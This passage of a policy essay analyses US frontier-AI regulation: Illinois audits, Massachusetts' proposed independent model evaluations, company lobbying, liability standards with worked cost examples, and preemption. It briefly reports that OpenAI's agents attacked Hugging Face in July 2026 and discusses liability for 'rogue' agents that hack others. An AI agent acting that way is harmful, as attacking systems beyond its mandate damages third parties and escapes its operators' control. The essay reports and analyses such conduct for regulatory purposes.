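OpenAI's support had a strategic purpose. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. Twelve days after the Senate vote, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the main state laws, including SB 315, into federal law and then override the states. The audit requirement begins eighteen months after the signing, which leaves Congress time to replace it. Agreeing to an audit in 2028 therefore required little of OpenAI and helped set a standard the company could accept.

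TechNet opposed the bill because it required audits without accepted standards for them. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) similarly argues that the law depends on a profession that does not yet exist. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that took decades to develop, and no comparable rules exist for AI models.

This objection has some merit. An auditor can easily check whether a developer ran the tests it promised or reported an incident on time. But if the developer promises "adequate" safeguards in its plan, the auditor has to decide what that means, and two competent auditors could disagree. The 2028 start date gives people time to write standards. In September 2026, Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's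 *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California may therefore help build the profession that Illinois needs.

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. An audit of the developer's own plan fits this view, because the plan can change with the technology and the auditor only has to keep up with the plan. But the audit is then only as demanding as the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a law can set a standard for plans, pointing to the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed, which required the protections to be reasonable.

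### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts would be the first state to require outside evaluations of the models themselves. The Massachusetts Senate added the rule to an economic development bill in July 2026. The amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), requires large frontier developers to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report must give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. It covers released models and any internal model that is materially more capable than the released ones.

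The developer must then pay for two separate outside checks.

| | Yearly audit | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the developer complied with the law? | How large is each type of catastrophic risk? |
| Frequency | Once a year | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Unredacted documents and other necessary material | The same, plus the developer's most capable models and answers to questions |
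| Who publishes the findings | The developer, as a summary and a redacted report | The evaluator, in its own redacted report |
| View of the developer's claims | Describes material departures from the rules | States any disagreement with the risk report and reviews its redactions |

The evaluator must also assess whether the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes other risks larger or harder to monitor. The rules concern catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The state could not use the findings to halt AI development. One person interviewed for GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) thought a government official should be able to block unsafe conduct, but acknowledged none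 of the state bills would allow this.

The amendment is meant to keep evaluators honest. An evaluator may not depend financially on the developer, and must tell the attorney general about its funding and its recent work for the developer. The developer may pay market rates but cannot make payment depend on the result. The attorney general would also publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them, and could rate them on the rigor of their work.

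Both outside checks could start as early as January 1, 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law takes effect to develop the plan for evaluators' qualifications. The first evaluations could therefore take place before those qualifications are set.

The bill had not passed by early December 2026. On July 8 the House voted 148 to 2 for its own version, which had no rules on frontier AI, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). A committee of three senators and three representatives has been negotiating since July 30, and its members include Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. If the two chambers do not agree by January 5, 2027, the bill dies. On December 3 the House's chief negotiator warned that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart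 was optimistic.

Governor Maura Healey, who has been courting AI companies, left the AI rules out of her original proposal. In September she called for federal rules, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026). The bill also contains $575.4 million in borrowing and a controversial change to a tax rebate that voters had approved, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). It could fail for reasons unrelated to AI, so its failure alone would not show that OpenAI or Google had defeated it.

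### OpenAI's objections

On August 18 and 19, OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and to Finegold, asking Massachusetts to copy the Illinois law, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Google also opposes the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, but OpenAI has explained its reasons more fully in public.

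OpenAI argues that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks lawmakers fear. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders, and a delay could leave those flaws open for longer. But the amendment does not require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The timing of evaluations depends on the calendar and the risk reports, so a company could release a model the day after an evaluator finished and face no new evaluation for months.

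The rule could still delay a release indirectly. The engineers who answer an evaluator's questions may also be preparing the next release, and a cautious legal department might hold a powerful model until the evaluator has reported. OpenAI's argument would be strong against a rule that required evaluation before release, but its strength against this rule depends on how companies choose to behave.

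OpenAI also objects to rules that differ from state to state. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". In testimony on Massachusetts AI bills, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that evaluation methods go out of date almost as soon as researchers introduce them, so states would probably measure the same things differently.

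The Massachusetts text partly avoids that problem because it leaves the methods to the evaluators. A developer could also give other states the same report, since one evaluation of a model's dangers is useful everywhere. Compliance would become expensive if a second state demanded its own tests, its own licensed evaluators and a different schedule. OpenAI's complaint is stronger as a warning about what other states might do than as an objection to the first state to act. Willing (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy* that in August OpenAI also suggested amending an existing law, SB 53, as part of its campaign for "compatible" state laws.

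Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and reassembling it every few months. The comparison fairly conveys the difference in effort. But a car inspector applies the state's standards to a vehicle that also had to meet federal safety standards, while the Illinois auditor checks a developer against a plan the developer wrote.

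### Why Anthropic takes the other side

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. Terms.Law (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state goes further than the last, and OpenAI's as an attempt to get the states to converge on one standard.

Anthropic's added cost may be lower because it already does some of the work. It published a risk report in February 2026, and METR reviewed the section on automated research. METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one, and an account of the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its report accordingly. This process closely resembles what Massachusetts would require. Anthropic has also announced that it is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

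Anthropic's rivals also have some experience with outside evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Taking part in one pilot is easier than commissioning an evaluation every four months, but the pilot shows that OpenAI and Google can give outsiders this kind of access.

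The fees are also too small to explain the split. The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation of the largest models would cost €410,000, so three a year would come to about €1.2 million. That is less than 0.01% of revenue for a firm that takes in $20 billion. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, and Anthropic had already paid all of it while OpenAI had paid none, the difference would be trivial for either company.

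The desire to raise rivals' costs explains little here, because an evaluation, like a safety plan, is a small fixed cost for a frontier developer. Anthropic could gain if an evaluator published worse findings about a competitor and business customers noticed. That became more realistic in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But evaluators would also publish findings about Anthropic, and it could not control what they found.

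Conviction explains Anthropic's support for outside testing better than its market position does. In August 2024 Anthropic raised a worry about weak safety plans, and an evaluator who examines the model instead of the plan directly addresses it. In June 2026 Anthropic also asked Congress for a similar national requirement, independent safety tests of the most powerful models (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). Its position stayed consistent over those two years while its place in the market changed a great deal.

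Concern for its reputation would lead Anthropic to the same position. The company presents itself as the careful developer, and when it wrote to Congress it was preparing to sell shares to the public. An evaluation rule lets it prove its carefulness to customers and investors, who have little reason to trust a company's own account. While the evaluations are favorable, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic supports the rule out of conviction or for its reputation. Its reaction to a damaging report would be more informative, as would its view of a rule that let the state act on such a report. Its support for the Massachusetts proposal does not show how it would view such a rule, because the proposal gives the state no such power.

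### Why a company may accept audits and resist evaluations

A developer has a lot of control over the outcome of an audit. It writes the plan, can revise it, and knows in advance what the auditor will check. It can fail only by breaking its own promises or the disclosure rules. In an evaluation, an outsider decides which risks to look for and can conclude that a model is dangerous even if the developer has kept every promise.

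An unfavorable finding can be expensive for a developer even if the state cannot act on it. Suppose an evaluation has a 2% chance of finding a problem serious enough for the developer to delay a new model by 30 days. If the developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and the model would raise that by 10%, the delay would cost about $164 million. The expected loss is therefore about $3.3 million per evaluation, several times the evaluation fee. An audit carries a similar risk, but the company can reduce it by promising less.

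Others may also act on the findings. An injured person's lawyer could use a report to show that the developer knew about a danger. The federal government can restrict a model, as it did in 2026 when it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video summary published with Zimmermann's article. Anthropic supported public evaluations in Massachusetts even after seeing that a government can restrict a model it considers dangerous.

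Auditors and evaluators also need different access. An auditor can do much of the work with documents and interviews, whereas the Massachusetts evaluator would use the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones. The amendment lets companies restrict note-taking and require reviewers to work on their premises. These limits help protect files, but an evaluator who has spent weeks with an unreleased model will remember what it can do.

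The science of evaluating models is also less settled than auditing, where disagreements can arise over vague promises. Evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all, so TechNet's complaint about missing standards applies even more strongly to them. A false alarm would publicly harm the developer but have little effect on the evaluator. A company can sincerely support outside scrutiny and still not want its reputation to depend on methods that may be obsolete within a year.

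The opposite error, an audit that is too lenient, may be just as likely. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work like financial accounting firms, which have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. Massachusetts forbids payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator may still want to be hired again. The amendment allows public or pooled funding, which could weaken this incentive, but the public money depends on a later decision by the legislature. Even then, the developer would still choose the evaluator and could hire a different one four months later.

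## Liability for harm

Unlike the testing laws and proposals in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, liability law makes developers compensate the people their models hurt. Lawmakers disagree about how much a victim should have to prove, who may sue, and whether following safety rules should give a company legal protection.

### What a victim must prove

A person who sues must always show that they suffered harm and that the company caused it. Liability standards differ in what else that person must show.

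| Standard | What else the victim must prove | Does taking care protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | No |
| Product liability | A defect in the design, manufacture or warnings | Sometimes, because American courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonable |
| Negligence | A failure to take reasonable care | Yes |
| Recklessness | That the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it | Yes, and ordinary carelessness is not enough to make it pay |

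American courts reserve strict liability mostly for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. For negligence, the judge Learned Hand proposed a famous test in 1947. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the chance of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain requirements. Courts normally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care, which a victim can rebut. A strong safe harbor makes compliance a complete defense, while a weak one, such as SB 1047's rule on the quality of safety plans, adds little to the protection companies already have.

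Who can sue also matters. Under a law such as SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce, a company faces one opponent with a limited budget, who may prefer to negotiate. If victims can sue, the company may face many plaintiffs in many courts. If 20 families each have a 25% chance of winning $20 million, the company's expected payout is $100 million before legal fees, and the families' lawyers can demand its internal documents during the lawsuits.

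### A 1-in-1,000 catastrophe

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and its developer must pay for whatever harm it causes. The expected cost is $10 million a year. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so what it expects to pay is

p × min(A, H)

where p is the yearly chance of the harm, H the size of the harm and A the company's assets. A firm with $2 billion in assets expects to pay $2 million a year, and its potential victims bear the other $8 million. A firm with $200 billion expects to pay the full $10 million. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this gap in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem".

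Liability therefore costs the rich firm five times as much for the same risk, though this is a smaller share of its assets (0.005% against 0.1%). But firms of such different sizes seldom create the same risk, since a model with more customers has more chances to do harm.

If the risk grows in proportion to revenue, the burden falls more heavily on richer firms. If a firm with $20 billion in revenue has a 1-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe, a startup with $50 million in revenue has a 1-in-400,000 chance. If the startup has $2 billion from investors, its expected payment is $5,000 a year, or 0.01% of revenue, compared with 0.05% for the large firm. A fixed cost would instead take a larger share of the startup's revenue.

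The standard of liability also affects whether a firm takes precautions. Suppose that each of the two firms with the same 1-in-1,000 risk could halve it with a safeguard costing $4 million a year. The safeguard prevents $5 million in expected harm, so a firm that skips it is negligent under Hand's test. The table shows each firm's yearly cost in millions of dollars, including the safeguard and the expected payments to victims.

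| Standard | Rich firm, no safeguard | Rich firm, safeguard | $2 billion firm, no safeguard | $2 billion firm, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Negligence | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Recklessness | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The rich firm buys the safeguard under strict liability or negligence, but negligence requires only reasonable care, which saves the firm $5 million a year compared with strict liability. It doesn't buy the safeguard under a recklessness standard, assuming that leaving it out is careless but not reckless. The smaller firm doesn't buy it under any of the three standards. A rich developer therefore has the most to gain from a weaker standard, and it has little financial reason to spend on safety unless the law is strict enough to make it pay for harm.

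### Uncertainty, insurance and control

Nobody knows the real probabilities. If the yearly chance of the $10 billion harm is 1 in 100, the rich firm's expected cost is $100 million a year, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the cost is $100,000 a year. A company can plan much more easily for a fine with a fixed maximum than for a risk it can only estimate to within a factor of 1,000.

Insurance would turn that risk into a known yearly premium, but insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base the premium on. The $2 billion firm also has little reason to buy $10 billion of cover, since most of the benefit would go to victims it could not otherwise pay. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would push insurers to study the risks, according to PPC Land (2026).

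Compulsory insurance would change who bears the cost. A premium covering the whole expected harm would cost either firm at least $10 million a year, which is 20% of the startup's $50 million in revenue. Liability would then burden small firms most, as fixed costs do, unless insurers based premiums on how much people used the model.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act led to industry-funded insurance pools, which paid roughly $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, warned that nuclear insurance works alongside safety regulation of a well-understood technology, and that copying only the financial part for AI would give up on preventing disasters.

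Liability is a particular problem for open-weight developers because they have less control over their models. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model product-liability bill that treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the AI model. Some users will foreseeably remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer would probably remain liable for harm they caused with it.

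Under the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, a deployer that substantially modifies or intentionally misuses a system could be liable as if it were the developer, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A deployer could also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. An American business that builds on a Chinese open-weight model could therefore inherit the model maker's liability, which would give it a reason to pay a solvent American developer instead.

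Both bills stop developers from using contracts to shift liability onto their customers. Developers and deployers have opposite interests in that rule, but both can oppose a bill that increases their total liability.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. The bill was presented at an April hearing as an initiative of OpenAI, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026). Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in favor of the bill.

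The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), an Illinois General Assembly bill, would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

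The shield would have applied only to the most severe harms. Families could have sued for ordinary negligence if a model's actions killed 99 people and caused little property damage, but they would have had to prove at least recklessness if the actions killed 100. In the worked example, the shield would have saved the rich firm up to $10 million a year and the $2 billion firm up to $2 million.

Qualifying for the shield would have been easy. A developer had to publish a safety plan, follow it before release, and publish a report with the model. The text did not require the developer to follow the plan after release to keep the shield. A developer with a similar plan could instead sign up to the EU's safety requirements or agree to testing by a federal agency, the two routes Lehane had asked Newsom to accept in 2025. Compliance with another state's similar law also counted, so a company that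 obeyed SB 53 might have qualified with almost no extra work.

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that victims of highly dangerous activities do not usually have to prove intent or recklessness. Oil spills and nuclear accidents, for example, are subject to strict liability. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said the company opposed the bill because transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Days after the hearing, Cunningham himself wrote that the final version was highly unlikely to include "sweeping liability relief".

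In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the safe harbor, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said the company had backed the bill as a step towards harmonized rules and had been silent about the liability provision.

That explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the core of the bill. SB 3444 required a safety plan only as a condition for the shield, so without the shield a developer would have had almost nothing to comply with. In April an OpenAI spokesperson had also told Wired that the company supported "approaches like this". OpenAI probably did want harmonized rules, since that matches what it had asked of California, but this does not make the company neutral on liability. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*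 (2026).

Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which was introduced in the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Optional, in return for the shield | Required, and good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out |
| Dangerous models | No ban | No use or release at unreasonable catastrophic risk |
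| Outside audit | None | Every year |
| Chatbots and children | Not covered | Safety plans and incident reports from large providers |
| Maximum penalty per violation | None stated | $1 million for developers, $50,000 for chatbot providers |
| Victims' lawsuits | Blocked for critical harms unless the developer was at least reckless | Left to existing law |

As introduced, SB 3261 requires large chatbot providers to plan for a child's death, injury or severe distress and to report deaths and injuries. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. That text does not make developers liable for these harms, although Munis reported that the bill would. SB 315, the audit law that grew out of SB 3261, also gives individuals no right to sue, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*. Anthropic was therefore defending existing liability, and its support for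 SB 3261 did not commit it to accepting more.

Anthropic's opposition to the shield is still hard to reconcile with the view that costs determine companies' positions. By May it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $900 billion, so it stood to gain about as much from the shield as any developer. Its position fits its 2024 request that California hold a developer partly liable if a weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. But Anthropic also gave up little by opposing SB 3444, since experts expected the bill to fail and a competitor was taking the blame for it.

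Support for SB 3261 is better evidence of conviction because the bill would have banned dangerous releases. In 2024, Anthropic objected to large penalties imposed before any harm occurred. The $1 million cap probably made this ban easier to accept.

### Europe's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue for negligence. A victim often cannot explain how a fault in an AI system led to a particular output. Under the proposal, a victim would have had to show that the defendant broke a relevant duty, that this probably influenced the output, and that the output caused the harm. The court would then have presumed the link between the fault and the output unless the defendant disproved it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

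The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Trade associations, including DIGITALEUROPE and the Computer & Communications Industry Association's European office, had argued against the directive, partly because the EU had just revised its product liability rules. Consumer groups wanted to keep it. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the directive, blamed pressure from industry lobbyists.

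The withdrawal could be a case of corrosive capture, since the directive would have helped victims and was dropped after the industry opposed it. But several national governments doubted that the directive was necessary, and they could have blocked it without any lobbying. A third possible cause is the American vice president JD Vance's attack on heavy AI regulation at a summit in Paris that same week.

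The revised Product Liability Directive survived and applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can presume a likely defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. Companies cannot contract out of this liability, and the directive removes countries' option to cap some payments.

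The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased AI system must therefore rely on national law. The withdrawn directive would have helped most in such cases.

In most countries, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defense that could matter a great deal for AI. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but this exemption may not cover a company that gives away model weights to promote its business.

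### Chatbots, rogue agents and Congress

American courts have begun to consider whether a chatbot is a product. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge allowed her product-liability claim to proceed in 2025. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026.

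By April 2026 at least seven families had sued AI companies over children's suicides, according to testimony by Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. The family of a school shooting victim also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the attacker instructions on using firearms. Millions of people use these products every day, so companies cannot dismiss the risk of such suits as remote.

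A product rule would make such suits easier to bring. At the April hearing in Illinois, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association argued against one because AI changes constantly and responds to what users type. She also argued that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment. Her first point has some merit, because judges usually ask whether a design was defective when the product was sold, and an AI system may change afterwards. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

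In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would set federal product liability standards for AI systems. Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) compares an AI system to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker. Under the bill, individuals and state attorneys general could sue in federal court, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers could ask the court to drop them from a case if the developer was available and solvent.

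Some federal bills would add liability, but the RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from it when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI and it makes an error. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would not protect developers who commit fraud or knowing misrepresentation. That protection is narrower than SB 3444's shield and easier to justify, because the professional can check the output and usually carries insurance.

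In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft bill that would give AI developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would override some state AI rules but might leave general consumer-protection law in place.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July shifted attention to AI systems that harm strangers. Existing law fits such cases badly. The main federal hacking statute requires intentional access, and a company's staff may not have intended what its agent did. Courts also usually deny negligence damages to strangers who have lost only money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House wanted lawsuits instead of new rules, but that experts thought American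 law might not cover rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected further conflict over who would pay.

California's AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In a letter supporting the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) pointed out that an AI system has no bank account or insurance to pay a victim with.

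Two proposals in Congress would go further. On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for companies whose agents hack others (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Six days later, House Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

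The companies' positions on liability in general are clearer than their positions on these drafts. Leading the Future, the political fund backed by OpenAI's Brockman, campaigns against liability rules. OpenAI said in April that it would accept state enforcement with penalties similar to those in California and New York, which are capped fines. Anthropic rejected a liability shield, but did not say in its statement on SB 3444 whether victims should gain new rights.

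Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing AI bills that cover company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters.

### How well liability works

Supporters of liability argue that it adapts to new products without a regulator. Garcia could sue over a kind of product that no legislature had foreseen, because the general duty not to sell dangerous products already covered it. A developer also knows more about its models than any agency does, and liability gives it an incentive to use that knowledge. This incentive is strongest when the developer can pay damages and victims can prove what happened.

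After a catastrophe, victims may struggle to prove that an AI developer caused the harm. Someone who builds a weapon with a model's help may have used many other sources, and courts are often reluctant to blame a manufacturer for a stranger's deliberate crime. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* proposed strict liability for frontier developers, comparing their work to blasting with explosives. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove causation, and the damage could exceed the company's assets.

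Weil has proposed that courts address the second problem by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become disasters. In the worked example, the $2 billion firm escapes $8 million a year of expected harm. If it has a 1-in-50 chance each year of a small accident caused by the same weakness, punitive damages of $400 million after that accident would add $8 million to its expected yearly cost. The firm could pay those damages, so it would have the same incentive as a rich one. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened.

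Companies have good reason to complain that liability is unpredictable. Juries in different states can reach different results on the same facts, and a developer cannot ask a court in advance whether a safeguard is adequate. Liability is also slow. Garcia's son died in February 2024, and the settlement came almost two years later, by which time the model he used was obsolete. A settlement sets no precedent, so other developers learn little about what the law requires of them.

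Slowness does not help the companies' case for a liability shield, because a published standard of care would address the complaint about unpredictability while still letting victims sue a developer that fell below it. SB 3444 would have given developers certainty mainly by leaving victims to bear the loss.

The objection about open-weight models is stronger. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from each use but could owe damages for any harm that results. Strict liability would put the most pressure on a rich developer such as Meta, which has assets to lose. A small laboratory with few assets, or a foreign one beyond the reach of American courts, could keep releasing similar models. Unless deployers were liable for the models they chose, the rule might change who releases open-weight models more than how dangerous the models are.

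## Backing a national rule that displaces state laws

A company that expects a strict law can sometimes do better by supporting a mild one. In the United States, a mild federal law can be especially valuable to such a company because Congress can preempt state laws, or override them on the same subject. OpenAI proposed this combination in June 2026, asking Congress to copy the main state safety laws and then override the states. It may have wanted to head off stricter laws, or it may have thought that one rule would cost less to obey than fifty.

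### Two reasons to want one rule

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained why companies sometimes cut pollution before a law requires it. Organizing and lobbying for a law is expensive, so citizens do it only if the law would improve enough on what companies already do. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by cutting pollution just enough that a law is no longer worth lobbying for.

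Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 30 and succeed half the time. If companies do nothing, citizens campaign and expect to gain 20. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth 40, a campaign would add only 30 on average, which just covers its cost. Citizens then have no reason to campaign, and they end up with 40 instead of 20. Maxwell and colleagues showed that companies and citizens can both gain this way. They also found that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where conservation groups had gained members, although those places may have differed in other ways.

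A preemptive law gives the public less protection than voluntary improvements by companies. Voluntary improvements have to satisfy campaigners, who can resume their campaign if companies backslide. A preemptive law only has to get through Congress, and afterwards campaigners cannot turn to a state legislature.

A company gains from a mild national law if

M < p × S

where M is the yearly cost of the mild law, S the yearly cost of the strict one, and p the chance that the strict one would otherwise pass. In the earlier example, a safety program added $1 million a year to the costs of a firm with $20 billion in revenue, and a 90-day delay to a new model cost it about $490 million. If the mild law requires only the program and the strict law adds the delay, the firm should take the mild law whenever the strict one has more than a 0.2% chance of passing. A firm with $50 million in revenue would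 pay $5 million for the program and lose $1.2 million from the delay, so it should take the mild law only if the strict one is at least 81% likely.

The cost of obeying many similar state laws is roughly

F × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − h)]

where F is the cost of obeying the first law, n the number of laws, and h the share of the work that carries over to the next one. If F is $5 million and h is 90%, fifty laws cost $29.5 million a year. That is 0.15% of the large firm's revenue and 59% of the small firm's. So far only California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier developers, and three laws would cost $6 million.

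The cost of complying with differing state laws is therefore a good argument for small firms, though those laws mostly exempt them, and a weak one for large developers. Large developers have more to fear from conflicting laws, or from a single state blocking a model's release. A company that only wants uniformity would accept a strict national rule, while one trying to avoid strict rules would accept only a mild one or none.

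### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states, for ten years, from enforcing most laws regulating AI. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The bill contained no federal safety rule to replace the state laws.

In submissions to the White House that March, OpenAI and Google had already asked for something similar. OpenAI proposed relief from state laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government, and Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Meanwhile, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly argued that good regulation could help the field advance.

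Anthropic opposed a proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei called it "too blunt" in a *New York Times* article and asked the White House and Congress for a national transparency standard, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* adds that he understood the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws, but objected that the ban would prevent state legislators from acting when there was no national plan.

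The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in July. The companies that had lobbied for the ban would have accepted having no rule at all, so they were not offering a mild rule in exchange for a strict one. Anthropic wanted a national rule first, and the transparency rule it asked for would have been a small burden on it.

### Federal action without Congress

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn by seeking to add it to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. The parties still disagreed about preemption at the end of the year, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

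On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept those laws. It did not repeal any state laws, which a president cannot do by executive order. It called for a draft national law but set no safety rule of its own.

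In 2026 the administration began to restrict AI models directly. In a June 2 order, it disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing regime. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department what legal authority and technical tests it had relied on, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo.

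Until June, developers worried about strict rules had mainly feared the states, but afterward they also had reason to want a federal law that limited the federal government.

### The House drafts of 2026

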